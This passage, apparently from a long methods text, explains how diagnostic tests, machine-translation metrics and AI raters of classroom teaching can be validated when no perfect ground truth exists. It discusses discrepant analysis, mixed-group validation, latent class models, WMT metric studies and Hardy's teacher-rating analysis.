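The FDA's guidance agrees with Hadgu and calls discrepant analysis "a more complicated wrong solution". Its example has 220 patients, of whom 51 have the disease. The new test finds 44 of the 51, so its true sensitivity is 86.3%. It disagrees with an imperfect comparison test on nine patients, and a perfect recheck agrees with the new test on eight of them. After the comparison results for those eight are corrected, the new test appears to have a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 100%.

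The error in sensitivity is much larger than in the chlamydia example because the two tests missed many of the same people. The new test missed seven sick patients and the comparison test missed 11. If those misses were unrelated, one or two sick patients would have tested negative on both, but six did. Nobody rechecked these six, because their two results matched.

A perfect rechecker shows which test is right more often when the two disagree, here by eight to one. But to estimate the new test's sensitivity and specificity, researchers must also recheck at least some of the patients on whom the tests agree. According to *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard*, Meier proposed in 1998 that laboratories recheck a random sample of these patients. The paper provides a way to analyse the results without assuming that the two tests' errors are unrelated.

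In the FDA's example, suppose researchers recheck all the disagreements, all 40 patients who are positive on both tests, and a random third of the 171 who are negative on both. On average, the 57 patients in that third would include two of the six hidden cases. Multiplying by three gives six, and the estimated sensitivity returns to 44 / 51 = 86.3%. But the estimate would be 97.8% if the sample happened to contain none of the hidden cases, and 77.2% if it happened to contain four.

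If no adequate reference exists and experts can't construct one, the guidance recommends reporting how often the tests agree without calling the results sensitivity and specificity. It suggests the terms "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", which are calculated the same way but don't imply that the comparison test is right. These recommendations are not legally binding.

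Not all researchers follow them. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* describes the extra tests on disputed samples but leaves them out of the performance figures, which is good practice. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test* reports figures for a chlamydia test that were calculated after researchers rechecked the disagreements by DNA sequencing. In urine samples, sequencing agreed with Xpert in only three of 11 disputes, fewer than expected by chance. The correction could still only raise Xpert's figures, and its reported sensitivity in urine was 100%.

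### Mixed-group validation

In 1966, decades before the chlamydia dispute, Dawes and Meehl proposed a way to validate a test without true labels. Their method, *mixed-group validation*, requires only two groups of patients and the share of each group that has the condition, called the base rate, so researchers don't need to know which individual patients have it.

Call the test's sensitivity s and its false alarm rate f, which is 1 minus its specificity. If a share p of a group is infected, the share who test positive is:

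positive rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose that 30% of the patients at a high-risk clinic are infected and 28.4% test positive. At an ordinary clinic, 10% are infected and 10.8% test positive. This gives two equations:

0.284 = 0.30 × s + 0.70 × f

0.108 = 0.10 × s + 0.90 × f

Multiplying the equation for the ordinary clinic by three and subtracting the other equation leaves 0.040 = 2 × f, so the false alarm rate is 2%. Putting that into either equation gives a sensitivity of 90%. Researchers can find both rates without knowing whether any particular patient is infected.

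The drawback is lower precision. The positive rate rises in a straight line with the base rate, and the sensitivity is the line's value at a base rate of 100%. Here researchers have to extend the line from base rates of 10% and 30% to 100%, which magnifies small errors. With 1,000 patients in each clinic, the 95% margin of error for sensitivity is about 14 percentage points. It would be only about 3 points if researchers knew which of the 2,000 patients were infected. *A Description of Mixed Group Validation* also found that the method always has a wider margin of error than one that uses known groups, and that it works best when the groups are nearly pure.

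The base rates must also be right. If researchers took them from culture, which misses a fifth of infections, they would use 24% and 8%. The equations would still give the correct false alarm rate of 2%, but they would also give an impossible sensitivity of 112%. If researchers took the base rates from another amplification test with the same error rates as the new one, they would use 28.4% and 10.8%, and the new test would appear perfect. This would happen even if the two tests were wrong about different patients.

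The method also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups. Suppose infections are more severe at the high-risk clinic, and the test finds 95% of them there but only 85% at the ordinary clinic. The equations then give a sensitivity of 98.5% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Both figures look plausible, but the sensitivity is higher than the test's true sensitivity at either clinic. *A Description of Mixed Group Validation* found that researchers may be able to detect only severe violations of the method's assumptions.

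Psychologists have mainly used the method where true labels are nearly impossible to get, such as in detecting *malingering* (faking or exaggerating symptoms). The usual studies compare known malingerers with honest patients, or ask volunteers to pretend. *Mixed group validation* (Frederick, 2000) proposed using mixed groups because researchers can seldom be certain who belongs in which group. *A Bayesian approach to mixed group validation of performance validity tests* (Mossman and Miller, 2015) applied a version of the method to a test for faked memory problems. Its results were consistent with earlier ones, but didn't require assuming that volunteers behave like real malingerers.

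### Clinicians' probabilities as base rates

Mixed-group validation can't be used if nobody knows the base rates, and Goldberg gave this as one reason to consider judgmental bootstrapping. In 1967 Dawes proposed using clinicians' probability judgements to estimate them. A clinician who doesn't know which patients have a disorder may still be able to say that one has a 30% chance of having it and another a 10% chance. Researchers can put all the patients given a 30% chance in one group and those given a 10% chance in another, then use the two equations.

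The clinician's opinion of any one patient can be quite unreliable, as long as the opinions are calibrated, meaning that about 30 of every 100 patients given a 30% chance of having the disorder really have it. A criterion too weak to label individual cases could therefore still help validate a more accurate test. Frederick and Bowden (2009) used the same idea for malingering in *Evaluating constructs represented by symptom validity tests in forensic neuropsychological assessment*. They allowed each person a different probability of malingering, and could use tests of fairly low validity to help validate others.

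Even if the clinician's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, the equations can make the test look better than it is when the clinician and the test make the same mistakes. Suppose some healthy patients have a misleading symptom that worries the clinician and also makes the test come back positive. More of these patients end up in the 30% group, so the test's false alarm rate is 4% there but 2% in the 10% group. If the test's true sensitivity is 90% in both groups, the equations give a sensitivity of 96.3% and a false alarm rate of 1.3%.

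### Two tests in two clinics

In 1980 the statisticians Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that researchers don't need the base rates if they give two tests to everyone in two groups. Their method is a *latent class model*, which treats each patient's true condition as hidden and estimates it from the pattern of test results. Meehl had worked on a related problem in the 1960s. In *Detecting Latent Clinical Taxa by Fallible Quantitative Indicators Lacking an Accepted Criterion*, he considered how to sort patients into types that researchers suspect exist but can identify only by imperfect signs, as when a physician first describes a new disease.

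The Hui–Walter model has six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each of the two tests, and the base rate in each of the two groups. Each group provides four counts, for patients who are positive on both tests, only the first, only the second, or neither. The four counts add up to the group's size, so only three are independent. Two groups therefore provide six independent counts, which matches the number of unknowns.

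Suppose that the ordinary and high-risk clinics each have 1,000 patients, and that everyone has both culture and the new test. The ordinary clinic then has the same counts as the original chlamydia example:

| New test | Culture | Ordinary clinic | High-risk clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 72 | 216 |
| Positive | Negative | 36 | 68 |
| Negative | Positive | 8 | 24 |
| Negative | Negative | 884 | 692 |

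Only two sets of base rates, sensitivities and specificities fit these counts. One is correct, and the other swaps infected and healthy people. Researchers can rule out the swapped set by assuming that the tests are better than chance.

The solution depends on three other assumptions. The base rates must differ between the clinics, since otherwise the second clinic adds no information. Each test must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both clinics. Among infected patients, a miss by one test must not make a miss by the other more likely, and the same must hold for false alarms among uninfected patients. Statisticians call this last assumption *conditional independence*.

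That last assumption is doubtful for two tests that look for the same bacterium. If a swab picks up very few bacteria, both tests may miss the infection. With independent misses, both tests miss two of the 100 infected patients at the ordinary clinic. Suppose that both miss eight instead, and that the same proportion holds at the high-risk clinic, while each test's true sensitivity stays the same. The Hui–Walter model then gives these results:

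| | Truth | Estimate with independent misses | Estimate with shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the new test | 90% | 90% | 97.5% |
| Sensitivity of culture | 80% | 80% | 86.8% |
| Infected patients, ordinary clinic | 100 | 100 | 92 |
| Infected patients, high-risk clinic | 300 | 300 | 276 |

The specificity estimates remain correct, but the model fails to account for many of the infections that both tests missed, so it overestimates the sensitivity of both. The wrong estimates fit all eight counts exactly, so the error can't be detected from the data.

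Adding tests or groups gives researchers spare counts, which they can use to check the model's fit or allow for some shared errors. For example, *Comparing urine samples and cervical swabs for Chlamydia testing* applied a latent class model to 1,809 specimens from 603 women. But an amplification test that gives a wrong result on a woman's swab may give a wrong result on her urine for the same reason.

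The FDA's guidance warns that different latent class models can fit the same data equally well and give very different estimates. In the example with shared misses, a model that allows for those misses fits the counts with a sensitivity of 90%, while the independent model fits the same counts with a sensitivity of 97.5%. The guidance therefore recommends reporting a range of results under different models and assumptions.

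## Translation metrics that outperformed crowd ratings

Until 2021, machine translation researchers had nothing better than crowd ratings to validate automatic metrics against. That year, a team at Google published a much more careful set of labels made by professional translators, and compared both the crowd ratings and the metrics with the new labels. Most of the metrics matched the new labels better than the crowd ratings did, even though WMT had used those ratings to validate the metrics.

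### How the yearly contest tested metrics

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest in which research groups translate the same texts with their systems. People rate the translations, and WMT ranks the systems by their average ratings. In a second contest, developers submit automatic metrics, and WMT ranks the metrics by how well their scores agree with the human ratings.

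Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) describe in *Experts, Errors, and Context* how the WMT translation contest changed its rating method. In 2006 the contest's own participants scored translations for accuracy and fluency on five-point scales. From 2008 to 2016 they ranked translations against each other, and from 2017 on, raters scored each translation on a continuous scale. Professional translators were too expensive, so WMT relied on researchers and crowd workers.

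In 2020 a mix of researchers and translators rated the English–German translations by comparing them with the English original. Crowd workers rated the Chinese–English translations without seeing the Chinese original, comparing them instead with a *reference*, a human translation of the same text. Raters scored each system on only some of the documents, and these differed between systems. After WMT removed unreliable raters, the English–German translations had an average of 0.47 ratings per segment (one or more sentences).

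Some of the metrics never used these ratings. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with the reference, and chrF does the same with sequences of characters. Learned metrics are neural networks trained on earlier ratings, so ratings were used both to train them and to test them. COMET-22, for example, converts the original, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and predicts a quality score from them. Its developers trained it on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019 and another collection of rated translations (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

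### Professional translators mark the errors

Freitag and colleagues used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which a translator marks errors instead of giving an overall score. For each language pair, they hired six professional translators who could see the whole document, with three checking each segment. The translators highlighted up to five errors per segment and gave each a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity.

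A major error adds 5 points to a segment's score and a minor error adds 1, except that minor punctuation errors add only 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse scores 25. Lower scores are better. For example, a sentence with one major mistranslation and two awkward phrases scores 7. The team tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings that still separated the systems.

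They applied this to 1,418 English–German segments and 2,000 Chinese–English segments from the 2020 contest, each with ten translations. Machines produced seven of the ten German translations and eight of the ten English ones, and people wrote the rest.

The new labels aren't perfect either. Individual translators varied in strictness by about 20% around the average for German and 30% for Chinese. But a separate group of six professionals, who scored the translations from 0 to 6 without marking errors, ranked the systems almost identically. Neither group knew who or what had produced each translation, and both ranked every human translation above every machine one. On single segments, the two groups' scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.5, so MQM is much more reliable for comparing systems than for judging one sentence. Nobody measured whether readers misunderstood the text, or any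 other outcome that would have tested for mistakes that professionals share.

### What the new labels showed

WMT's old ratings agreed poorly with MQM. With each system counted as one case, the metrics' average Pearson correlation for English–German was 0.54 with WMT's ratings and 0.88 with MQM. For Chinese–English, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.55. Freitag and colleagues found that almost all the metrics agreed with MQM better than the ratings did. The ranking of the metrics also changed completely when MQM replaced the ratings, so developers who had picked a metric by its agreement with the ratings had often picked the wrong one.

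The published scores also show how often each method ranked two machine systems in the same order as MQM did. The metrics' figures are approximate because they are converted from average rank correlations.

| Method | English–German (21 pairs) | Chinese–English (28 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's ratings | 14 | 18 |
| Crowd workers, one score for every segment | 19 | 16 |
| Professional translators, three scores for every segment | 20 | 27 |
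| Average metric | about 17 | about 20 |
| Average word-overlap metric | about 18 | about 19 |

The metrics beat WMT's ratings by only two or three pairs, which could be luck with so few systems. But for English–German, the crowd workers in the second row, whom Freitag and colleagues recruited themselves, did better than the average metric. These workers scored every segment of every system, so differences between the rated documents couldn't distort their ranking. WMT had only about 670 English–German ratings per system. Freitag and colleagues estimated that even MQM needs about 950 for a reliable ranking, so some of the error in the old ratings probably came from having too few of them. For Chinese–English, however, scoring every segment didn't help the crowd workers.

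Freitag and colleagues report that the correlation between WMT's ratings and MQM was negative for Chinese–English. The one human translation that WMT rated accounts for much of this. It came last of nine in the ratings, although the MQM translators found far fewer errors in it than in any machine translation. The Pearson correlation is about −0.69 with that translation included and about 0.28 without it. Even the positive figure is fragile, because without WMT's adjustment for the strictness of individual raters, the rank correlation among the eight machine systems is also negative.

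### Did the metrics share the raters' errors?

If a metric and the raters make unrelated errors, their correlation should equal the product of their validity coefficients. With MQM as the truth for the seven English–German systems, the metrics have an average validity of 0.88 and the ratings about 0.61. The product is 0.54, which is also the average correlation Freitag and colleagues found between metrics and ratings. A match this close on seven systems is partly luck, but error in the ratings is enough to explain the low agreement.

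The Chinese–English figures don't fit as well. The product is 0.55 × 0.28 = 0.15, but the metrics and ratings correlated at 0.32. The excess suggests shared error, and the reference is a likely source. Crowd workers who compare a translation with a reference tend to mark it down for different wording, and so does a metric that counts shared words. Consistent with this explanation, the word-overlap metrics had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with the Chinese–English ratings but only 0.34 with MQM. For English–German, where raters worked from the original, the average was 0.47 with the ratings and 0.68 with MQM.

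### Why simple metrics did well too

BLEU and chrF weren't trained on labels, so averaging out random errors in training labels can't fully explain the metrics' accuracy. In English–German, the word-overlap metrics had an average rank correlation of 0.68 with MQM, slightly above the average of 0.64 for all metrics. Similarly, equal-weight models beat models fitted to clinicians' judgements.

The simple metrics have the advantage of being consistent. They also use a reference translation, which gives them information from a human translator that isn't in the ratings.

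WMT's 2025 results support the second explanation. In some language pairs the raters placed the reference alone in the top group, while in others they ranked it below many machine translations. Where the reference was poor, the average correlation with the ratings of systems was 0.15 lower for both chrF and BLEU, but 0.11 to 0.20 higher for ten of the metrics that didn't use a reference. The comparison involves different languages, so reference quality may not explain all of the difference, but the pattern fits the idea that the accuracy of word-overlap metrics depends on the translator who wrote the reference.

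### Translations better than any machine's

The metrics did much worse when Freitag and colleagues also used them to score human translations. Adding two human translations to the seven English–German systems lowered the metrics' average rank correlation with MQM from 0.64 to 0.12. Adding one to the Chinese–English systems lowered it from 0.44 to 0.16.

These averages imply a systematic mistake. Adding two human translations to seven machine ones creates 15 new pairs, and the average metric ordered only about three of them correctly, while random guessing would have got seven or eight right. In Chinese–English, the average metric got fewer than one of eight new pairs right, so it usually ranked the human translation below nearly every machine translation.

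One of the two German additions was an existing human translation that linguists had rewritten to use different words and sentence structures wherever possible. WMT's raters ranked it last of ten, while the professionals ranked it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think people without translation training prefer literal translations because those are easier to check. A word-overlap metric would probably make the same mistake as WMT's raters, since the rewriting removed many of the words that the translation shared with the reference.

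Checking the metrics against the old crowd ratings would not have revealed the failure. For English–German, the metrics' average agreement with the crowd ratings fell only from 0.44 to 0.39 when the human translations were included. For Chinese–English, the metrics' agreement with the professionals fell, but their agreement with the crowd rose from 0.31 to 0.43 because both the metrics and the crowd workers ranked the human translation near the bottom.

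This means that a metric's validity applies to the range of outputs developers tested it on. The seven English–German systems had MQM scores between 2.02 and 2.99, while the three human translations scored between 0.75 and 1.41. If a developer improved the best system until it translated as well and as freely as a professional, a metric that correlated at 0.88 with quality among the old systems could give the new system a lower score, and the developer might discard the better system.

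The human translations were better than the machine translations but also differed in style, so the experiment can't show that metrics fail on every better translation. Metrics might correctly score a system that made fewer mistakes but translated just as literally. Still, researchers couldn't have discovered the metrics' failure on human translations from the machine translations alone, however many the professionals had checked. To find out whether a metric works for better systems, researchers need to include better outputs in the validation set, written by experts if no machine can produce them, and repeat the validation as systems improve.

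### Ranking human annotators beside the metrics

WMT released new MQM labels every year after this study, and researchers came to treat them as the standard. Metrics also improved, raising the question of whether they were now as accurate as the people who produced the MQM labels. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) tested this in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, using the 2020 data from Freitag and colleagues and WMT data from 2022 to 2024.

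The researchers treated one set of MQM labels as the truth and scored the other human annotators against it, as if those annotators were metrics. For this they needed translations that several people had judged independently. A set of labels usually combines the work of several raters, so the same person could have contributed to both the truth and the labels being scored against it, which would have inflated the agreement between them. The researchers therefore kept only segments for which they could divide the raters into groups with no members in common. This left between 145 and 1,065 segments in each of seven test sets.

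They used WMT's two measures of accuracy. The first compares whole systems in pairs, and an annotator or metric scores higher when its ranking of a pair has the same order as the true ranking and similar statistical confidence. The second is the share of pairs of translations of the same segment that the annotator or metric orders correctly, including ties. The table gives the percentage scores of the best human annotator and the best of the leading metrics on each measure.

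| Test set | Systems: best human | Systems: best metric | Single translations: best human | Single translations: best metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 English–German | 96.5 | 86.8 | 58.9 | 51.7 |
| 2020 Chinese–English | 92.1 | 72.6 | 55.7 | 50.6 |
| 2022 English–German | 94.5 | 94.9 | 61.1 | 59.3 |
| 2022 English–Chinese | 87.2 | 87.7 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| 2023 English–German | 93.5 | 94.5 | 58.4 | 62.5 |
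| 2023 Chinese–English | 95.5 | 93.2 | 52.9 | 54.6 |
| 2024 English–Spanish | 80.1 | 86.1 | 63.8 | 69.2 |

People were clearly better than the metrics in 2020. From 2022 the metrics were about as good as people at ranking systems, and in 2023 and 2024 they were better at ranking single translations. Many of the differences between people and metrics in ranking systems are too small to be statistically significant. The comparison also slightly favours the metrics, because the best of dozens of metrics is more likely to have been lucky than the best of a few people.

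Proietti and colleagues think it is too early to claim that metrics match people, for three reasons. The first is how ties are treated. Most metrics give scores with many decimal places, so two translations almost never get the same score. WMT's measure therefore treats small differences as ties, using the cut-off that best fits the ground truth. Human annotators give whole numbers or count errors, which leaves much less to adjust. This may explain why they ranked much lower on single translations than on systems.

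Their second reason is that some of the human annotations may be poor. On the 2023 English–German data, most annotators ranked systems no better than BLEU did. Unclear instructions or careless raters could have caused this, though that test set was also the one with only 145 segments. If the annotators were weak, a metric's outperforming them is little evidence that it would outperform a good annotator.

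The third explanation is that the test sets may be too easy. One control metric takes only the translation as input, so it can measure fluency but not correctness. It still matched a human annotator at ranking systems and did better at ranking single translations. The translations therefore probably differed mainly in small matters of style, in which case the test reveals little about whether metrics can detect serious mistakes.

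Errors shared with the labels could also inflate the metrics' results. Many recent metrics are trained on MQM labels, and Proietti and colleagues point to one team that reached exceptionally high agreement by fitting its metric to the individual raters who produced the ground-truth labels. Such a metric may have learned the raters' habits as well as their skill at judging translations.

This weakness affected the 2021 comparison less, because its metrics were entries from the 2020 contest and Freitag and colleagues collected the professional labels afterwards. Once developers could train on those labels, a metric's agreement with them became weaker evidence of its accuracy.

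### Harder tests in 2025

WMT made its 2025 contest harder by using a program to pick difficult source texts and by making the segments longer. The metrics contest covered 16 language pairs. For 14 of them, WMT replaced MQM with a quicker method, error span annotation (ESA), in which a rater highlights the errors and then scores the translation from 0 to 100. The table uses results from Lavie and colleagues to show how well five of the metrics agreed with the raters, averaged over the 14 language pairs that had references.

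| Metric | All systems | Without systems likely tuned on metrics | Single segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 (learned) | 0.711 | 0.756 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 (learned) | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |

Language-model judges were the best at ranking systems but poor at scoring single segments, where simple metrics such as chrF led. COMET-22 ranked systems less accurately than BLEU, a metric from 2002. Lavie and colleagues call the strength of the simple metrics surprising. When they used an older measure of agreement on systems, the order of the metrics barely changed.

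Developers often train a translation system to score well on a metric such as COMET, and the system can learn to produce translations that the metric overrates. Lavie and colleagues repeated the analysis with only general-purpose language models and public translation services, which were unlikely to have been trained this way. COMET-22's agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770, closing its gap with BLEU, while BLEU's and chrF's agreement barely changed. They warn developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

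*Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), however, found that the learned metrics COMET and MetricX agreed with human judgements much better than BLEU and chrF++ (a variant of chrF) did, even though neither learned metric's training ratings included Esperanto. For translation from Spanish into Esperanto, BLEU's rankings were close to random.

In the 2025 contest, metrics also failed on the worst translations. Some systems answered in the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters when the task asked for Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well the metrics identified translations that a rater had scored below 10 out of 100. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of bad translations that were flagged with the share of flagged translations that were bad. The table compares a second human rater with the best metric for each language.

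| Translations from English into | Second human rater | Best metric |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% |
| Serbian | 86% | 74% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 67% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 54% |
| Estonian | 24% | 23% |
| Russian | 13% | 16% |

The human rater was much better in the three languages where systems had used the wrong language, dialect or script, and about the same or worse in the others. The Arabic figure of 84% is less impressive than it looks, because a control metric that isn't given the translation scored 76%. This is probably because so many of the translations were bad that flagging all of them would do nearly as well. Many of the real metrics also scored 76% or 77%.

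Agreement between judges did little to reveal when one of them was poor at detecting bad translations. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports that the scores of two language-model judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, correlated at 0.74 on Egyptian Arabic, one of their higher correlations in any language. Yet Command A detected bad Arabic translations barely better than the control metric did.

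### New labels in 2026

WMT changed its standard again in 2026, to *contrastive* ESA, in which raters see several translations of the same text at once. WMT (2026) also told participants that any references would now be machine translations that people had corrected or that software had selected and reviewed. This could weaken word-overlap metrics, because a corrected machine translation contains less independent work by a human translator and tends to resemble the output of similar systems, which would give those systems an unearned advantage.

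Developers had to build their metrics before they had seen much data from the new method. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) describe a judge based on GPT-5.4 that scores each segment and counts any segment above a cut-off as free of errors. The best cut-off for the 2025 labels might be wrong for the new ones, so they looked for a version whose accuracy changed little as the cut-off moved, rather than choosing the one with the highest peak accuracy on old data.

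The main result of the 2026 metrics contest was that small open models had become competitive with larger ones. The findings paper, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme, is titled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, reports a similar result for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. When ranking systems, these models agreed with human judgements more than human annotators agreed with each other, but that alone doesn't establish that they are more accurate than a panel of annotators.

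People are still clearly better than metrics at judging unfamiliar material. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested metrics on texts about chemistry, a subject the metrics hadn't been trained on. The metrics' agreement with human annotators was between 0.78 and 0.83, while the annotators agreed with each other at 0.96. Agreement of 0.80 might look excellent for news translations on which annotators often disagree, so Schmidt and colleagues recommend always comparing a metric's agreement with the agreement between people on the same texts.

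## Classroom ratings: an apparent gain over experts that partly disappeared

Some translation metrics agree with human annotators more than the annotators agree with each other. Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, found the same for models that rate how well teachers teach, then ran stricter tests of whether the models were better than the experts. The models' advantage remained for some aspects of teaching but disappeared for others.

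### The lessons, the experts and the models

The ratings come from a study of 317 fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics teachers in four US school districts. Experts watched videos of the lessons and scored them with the Mathematical Quality of Instruction rubric. It has 13 items, such as how well the teacher explains ideas and deals with students' errors. For every seven and a half minutes of a lesson, a rater gave each item a score from 1 to 3.

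The 63 raters had backgrounds in mathematics, passed a certification exam and attended regular meetings to keep their scoring consistent. They still agreed poorly, and the rank correlation between two raters ranged from 0.19 to 0.47, depending on the item.

Hardy compared the experts with two kinds of model that read transcripts of the same lessons. The *encoders* were five neural networks that Hardy trained on the experts' ratings and tested on lessons left out of the training. Their transcripts didn't identify the speaker. The *GPT models* were ChatGPT with three prompts, from a 2023 study by Rose Wang and Dorottya Demszky. They weren't trained on the experts' ratings, and they scored only four of the items. Their material was easier because Wang and Demszky had picked the cleanest stretches of transcript and marked who was speaking.

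### Better than the experts by the usual measures

On all 13 items, the encoders' ratings correlated more strongly with a randomly chosen expert's ratings than another expert's did. For teacher explanations, the correlation was 0.46 for the encoders and 0.27 for the experts. The encoders also beat the experts on nine items by Cohen's kappa and on seven by percentage agreement. The GPT models did worse than the experts on every measure, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12.

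If the encoders' errors were unrelated to the experts', these correlations would show that the encoders were more accurate than a single expert. For teacher explanations, they would imply a validity of √0.27 = 0.52 for an expert and 0.46 / 0.52 = 0.89 for the encoders. But the encoders learned from the same group of raters, so they could easily have learned some of the same errors.

### Splitting the variance

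*Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach helped develop, splits the variance in ratings by its source. A lesson may get a high score because the teacher is good, because that day's lesson went well or because the rater is lenient. The remainder is the variance these sources don't explain.

Researchers can separate the sources of variance by comparing different pairs of ratings. Two experts' scores for the same lesson have the teacher and the lesson in common, while their scores for different lessons by the same teacher have only the teacher in common. The difference between the correlations for these two kinds of pairs is the lesson's share of the variance. Hardy used a regression model to estimate all the shares at once. The table gives these shares for two items, with the correlations they imply.

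| | Teacher explanations | Use of several solution methods |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Lesson | 21.3% | 51.0% |
| Rater's general strictness | 22.0% | 3.9% |
| Rater's strictness with particular teachers | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Remainder | 45.0% | 28.1% |
| Implied correlation, two experts and one lesson | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Implied correlation, two experts and two lessons by one teacher | 0.12 | 0.13 |

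A school that wants to know how good a teacher is learns about equally little from one rating of solution methods or one rating of explanations. When the experts rate the same lesson, they agree about twice as much on solution methods as on explanations, but mainly because lessons differ so much in how many methods come up.

The split also shows that ratings improve when experts rate different lessons by the same teacher. If five experts rate one lesson for solution methods, the teacher accounts for only 18% of the variance in their average, because all five saw the same unrepresentative lesson. If each rates a different lesson, the share rises to 42%.

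### Consistency from lesson to lesson

Hardy used the same method to measure how consistently each group of raters scored a teacher across lessons. The coefficient is the teacher's share of the variance after removing differences in how strict raters are in general. For the experts' ratings of explanations, it is 11.7 / 78 = 0.15.

The encoders had beaten the experts on all 13 items by correlation, but on only eight by this coefficient. On three items, including teacher explanations, the encoders' coefficient was zero. When Hardy analysed the items in a single model instead of one at a time, the experts scored 0.114, the encoders 0.106 and the GPT models 0.007.

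Hardy's explanation for the zero on teacher explanations is that the encoders could detect the kind of talk that goes with high scores, but not whether the teacher or a student was speaking. Their coefficient for students' explanations was also zero, which fits this explanation.

A zero may also be partly due to chance. The test set held about a tenth of the lessons, or roughly 160, so few teachers can have had several lessons in it, and estimating consistency across lessons requires such teachers. Low consistency also matters less to someone who wants to rate a particular lesson and not the teacher, and an encoder could do that well and still score zero here.

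### Correcting for the experts' unreliability

Hardy also tested whether the models and the experts were measuring the same thing. The test correlated an expert's score for one lesson with a model's score for a different lesson by the same teacher. Hardy then applied Spearman's correction for attenuation to teachers, dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the experts' and models' consistency coefficients.

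For most items, the corrected correlation between the encoders and the experts was close to 1. The corrected correlation between the GPT models and the experts was low, so noise in the experts' ratings doesn't explain why those models agreed with the experts so little. For teacher explanations, the correlation couldn't be corrected because the encoders' coefficient was zero. Hardy took this as a sign that the encoders' high correlation with the experts on that item may have been spurious.

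The corrected values are very imprecise. For the handling of student errors, the coefficients are 0.13 and 0.10, so the correction divides the raw correlation by about 0.11, which turns 0.05 into 0.44 and 0.11 into almost 1. Hardy warns that a corrected value of 1 doesn't mean perfect agreement. The value would also be 1 if the encoders had learned a bias that all the experts share.

### Strictness and race

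Hardy next estimated how strict and how erratic each rater was, using a *hierarchical rater model*, which treats the correct score as unknown and assumes that each rater's scores cluster around it, shifted up by leniency or down by strictness. If the correct score is 2, a fairly steady rater who is neither strict nor lenient might give a 2 about 79% of the time, and a 1 or a 3 about 11% each. An equally steady rater who is half a point too strict would give 1 and 2 equally often and almost never a 3.

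The encoders did at least as well as the experts on three of the four items that all the raters had scored, and the result on the fourth was unclear. The GPT models did worse on all four.

Hardy then estimated each rater's strictness separately for Black and White teachers. The GPT models rated Black teachers more harshly, apparently by an average of 0.62 on a standardised scale. Hardy suggests that the models may have had trouble with African American English. On the same four items, the encoders rated the two groups at least as evenly as the experts did.

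Some of the experts were biased too. One rated Black teachers much more harshly than White ones, especially on an item about lack of clarity. For that item, raters are trained to ask what the teacher was trying to say, which is harder to judge if they don't know the teacher's dialect.

This method can find a rater who is more biased than the others, but if every rater marked Black teachers down by the same amount, the result would look the same as a real difference in teaching. Treating teachers as evenly as the experts do is therefore a weak guarantee of fairness.

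### When raters see the model's scores

Schools would probably use such a model alongside a human observer. Hardy estimated the effect of this pairing from the variance shares, without showing any scores to real observers. The calculation combines a person's rating after watching 15 minutes of a lesson with a model's score for the whole lesson.

Adding the GPT models made the ratings less reliable than the person's alone, because the models' scores varied for reasons almost unrelated to the teacher. Adding three encoders improved reliability on some items. In one example, an administrator who watched two lessons with the encoders' help would produce ratings as reliable as those of two administrators who watched five lessons each, with 80% less observation.

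The table gives Hardy's verdicts on whether the encoders were at least as good as the experts or, in the last row, whether they would help.

| Test | Teacher explanations | Imprecise language | Handling of student errors | Student questions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with an expert | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other agreement measures | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Consistency across a teacher's lessons | No | Yes | No | No |
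| Corrected correlation | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Strictness and steadiness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Even treatment of Black and White teachers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usefulness to a human observer | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

Only the advantage on imprecise language survived every stricter test. Hardy advises against using even the encoders in schools yet.

The calculation doesn't cover observers who change their own scores after seeing the model's. Suppose two observers each have a validity of 0.60 and their scores correlate at 0.36, while a nearly useless model has a validity of 0.10 and errors unrelated to theirs. If both observers move their scores halfway towards the model's, their validity falls to 0.48, but the correlation between them rises to 0.70. The model's correlation with each observer's scores also rises, from 0.06 to 0.73, so anyone who used these scores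 to validate the model would think it was good.

A better model, with a validity of 0.50, would raise the raters' validity to 0.68 and their correlation with each other to 0.75. Agreement rises by about the same amount whether the model raises or lowers the raters' validity. Researchers validating a model should therefore collect the human scores before the raters see the model's.

In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) call the two dangers automation bias and circular validation. They recommend also testing whether labels predict the intended outcome.

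### Whether students learned more

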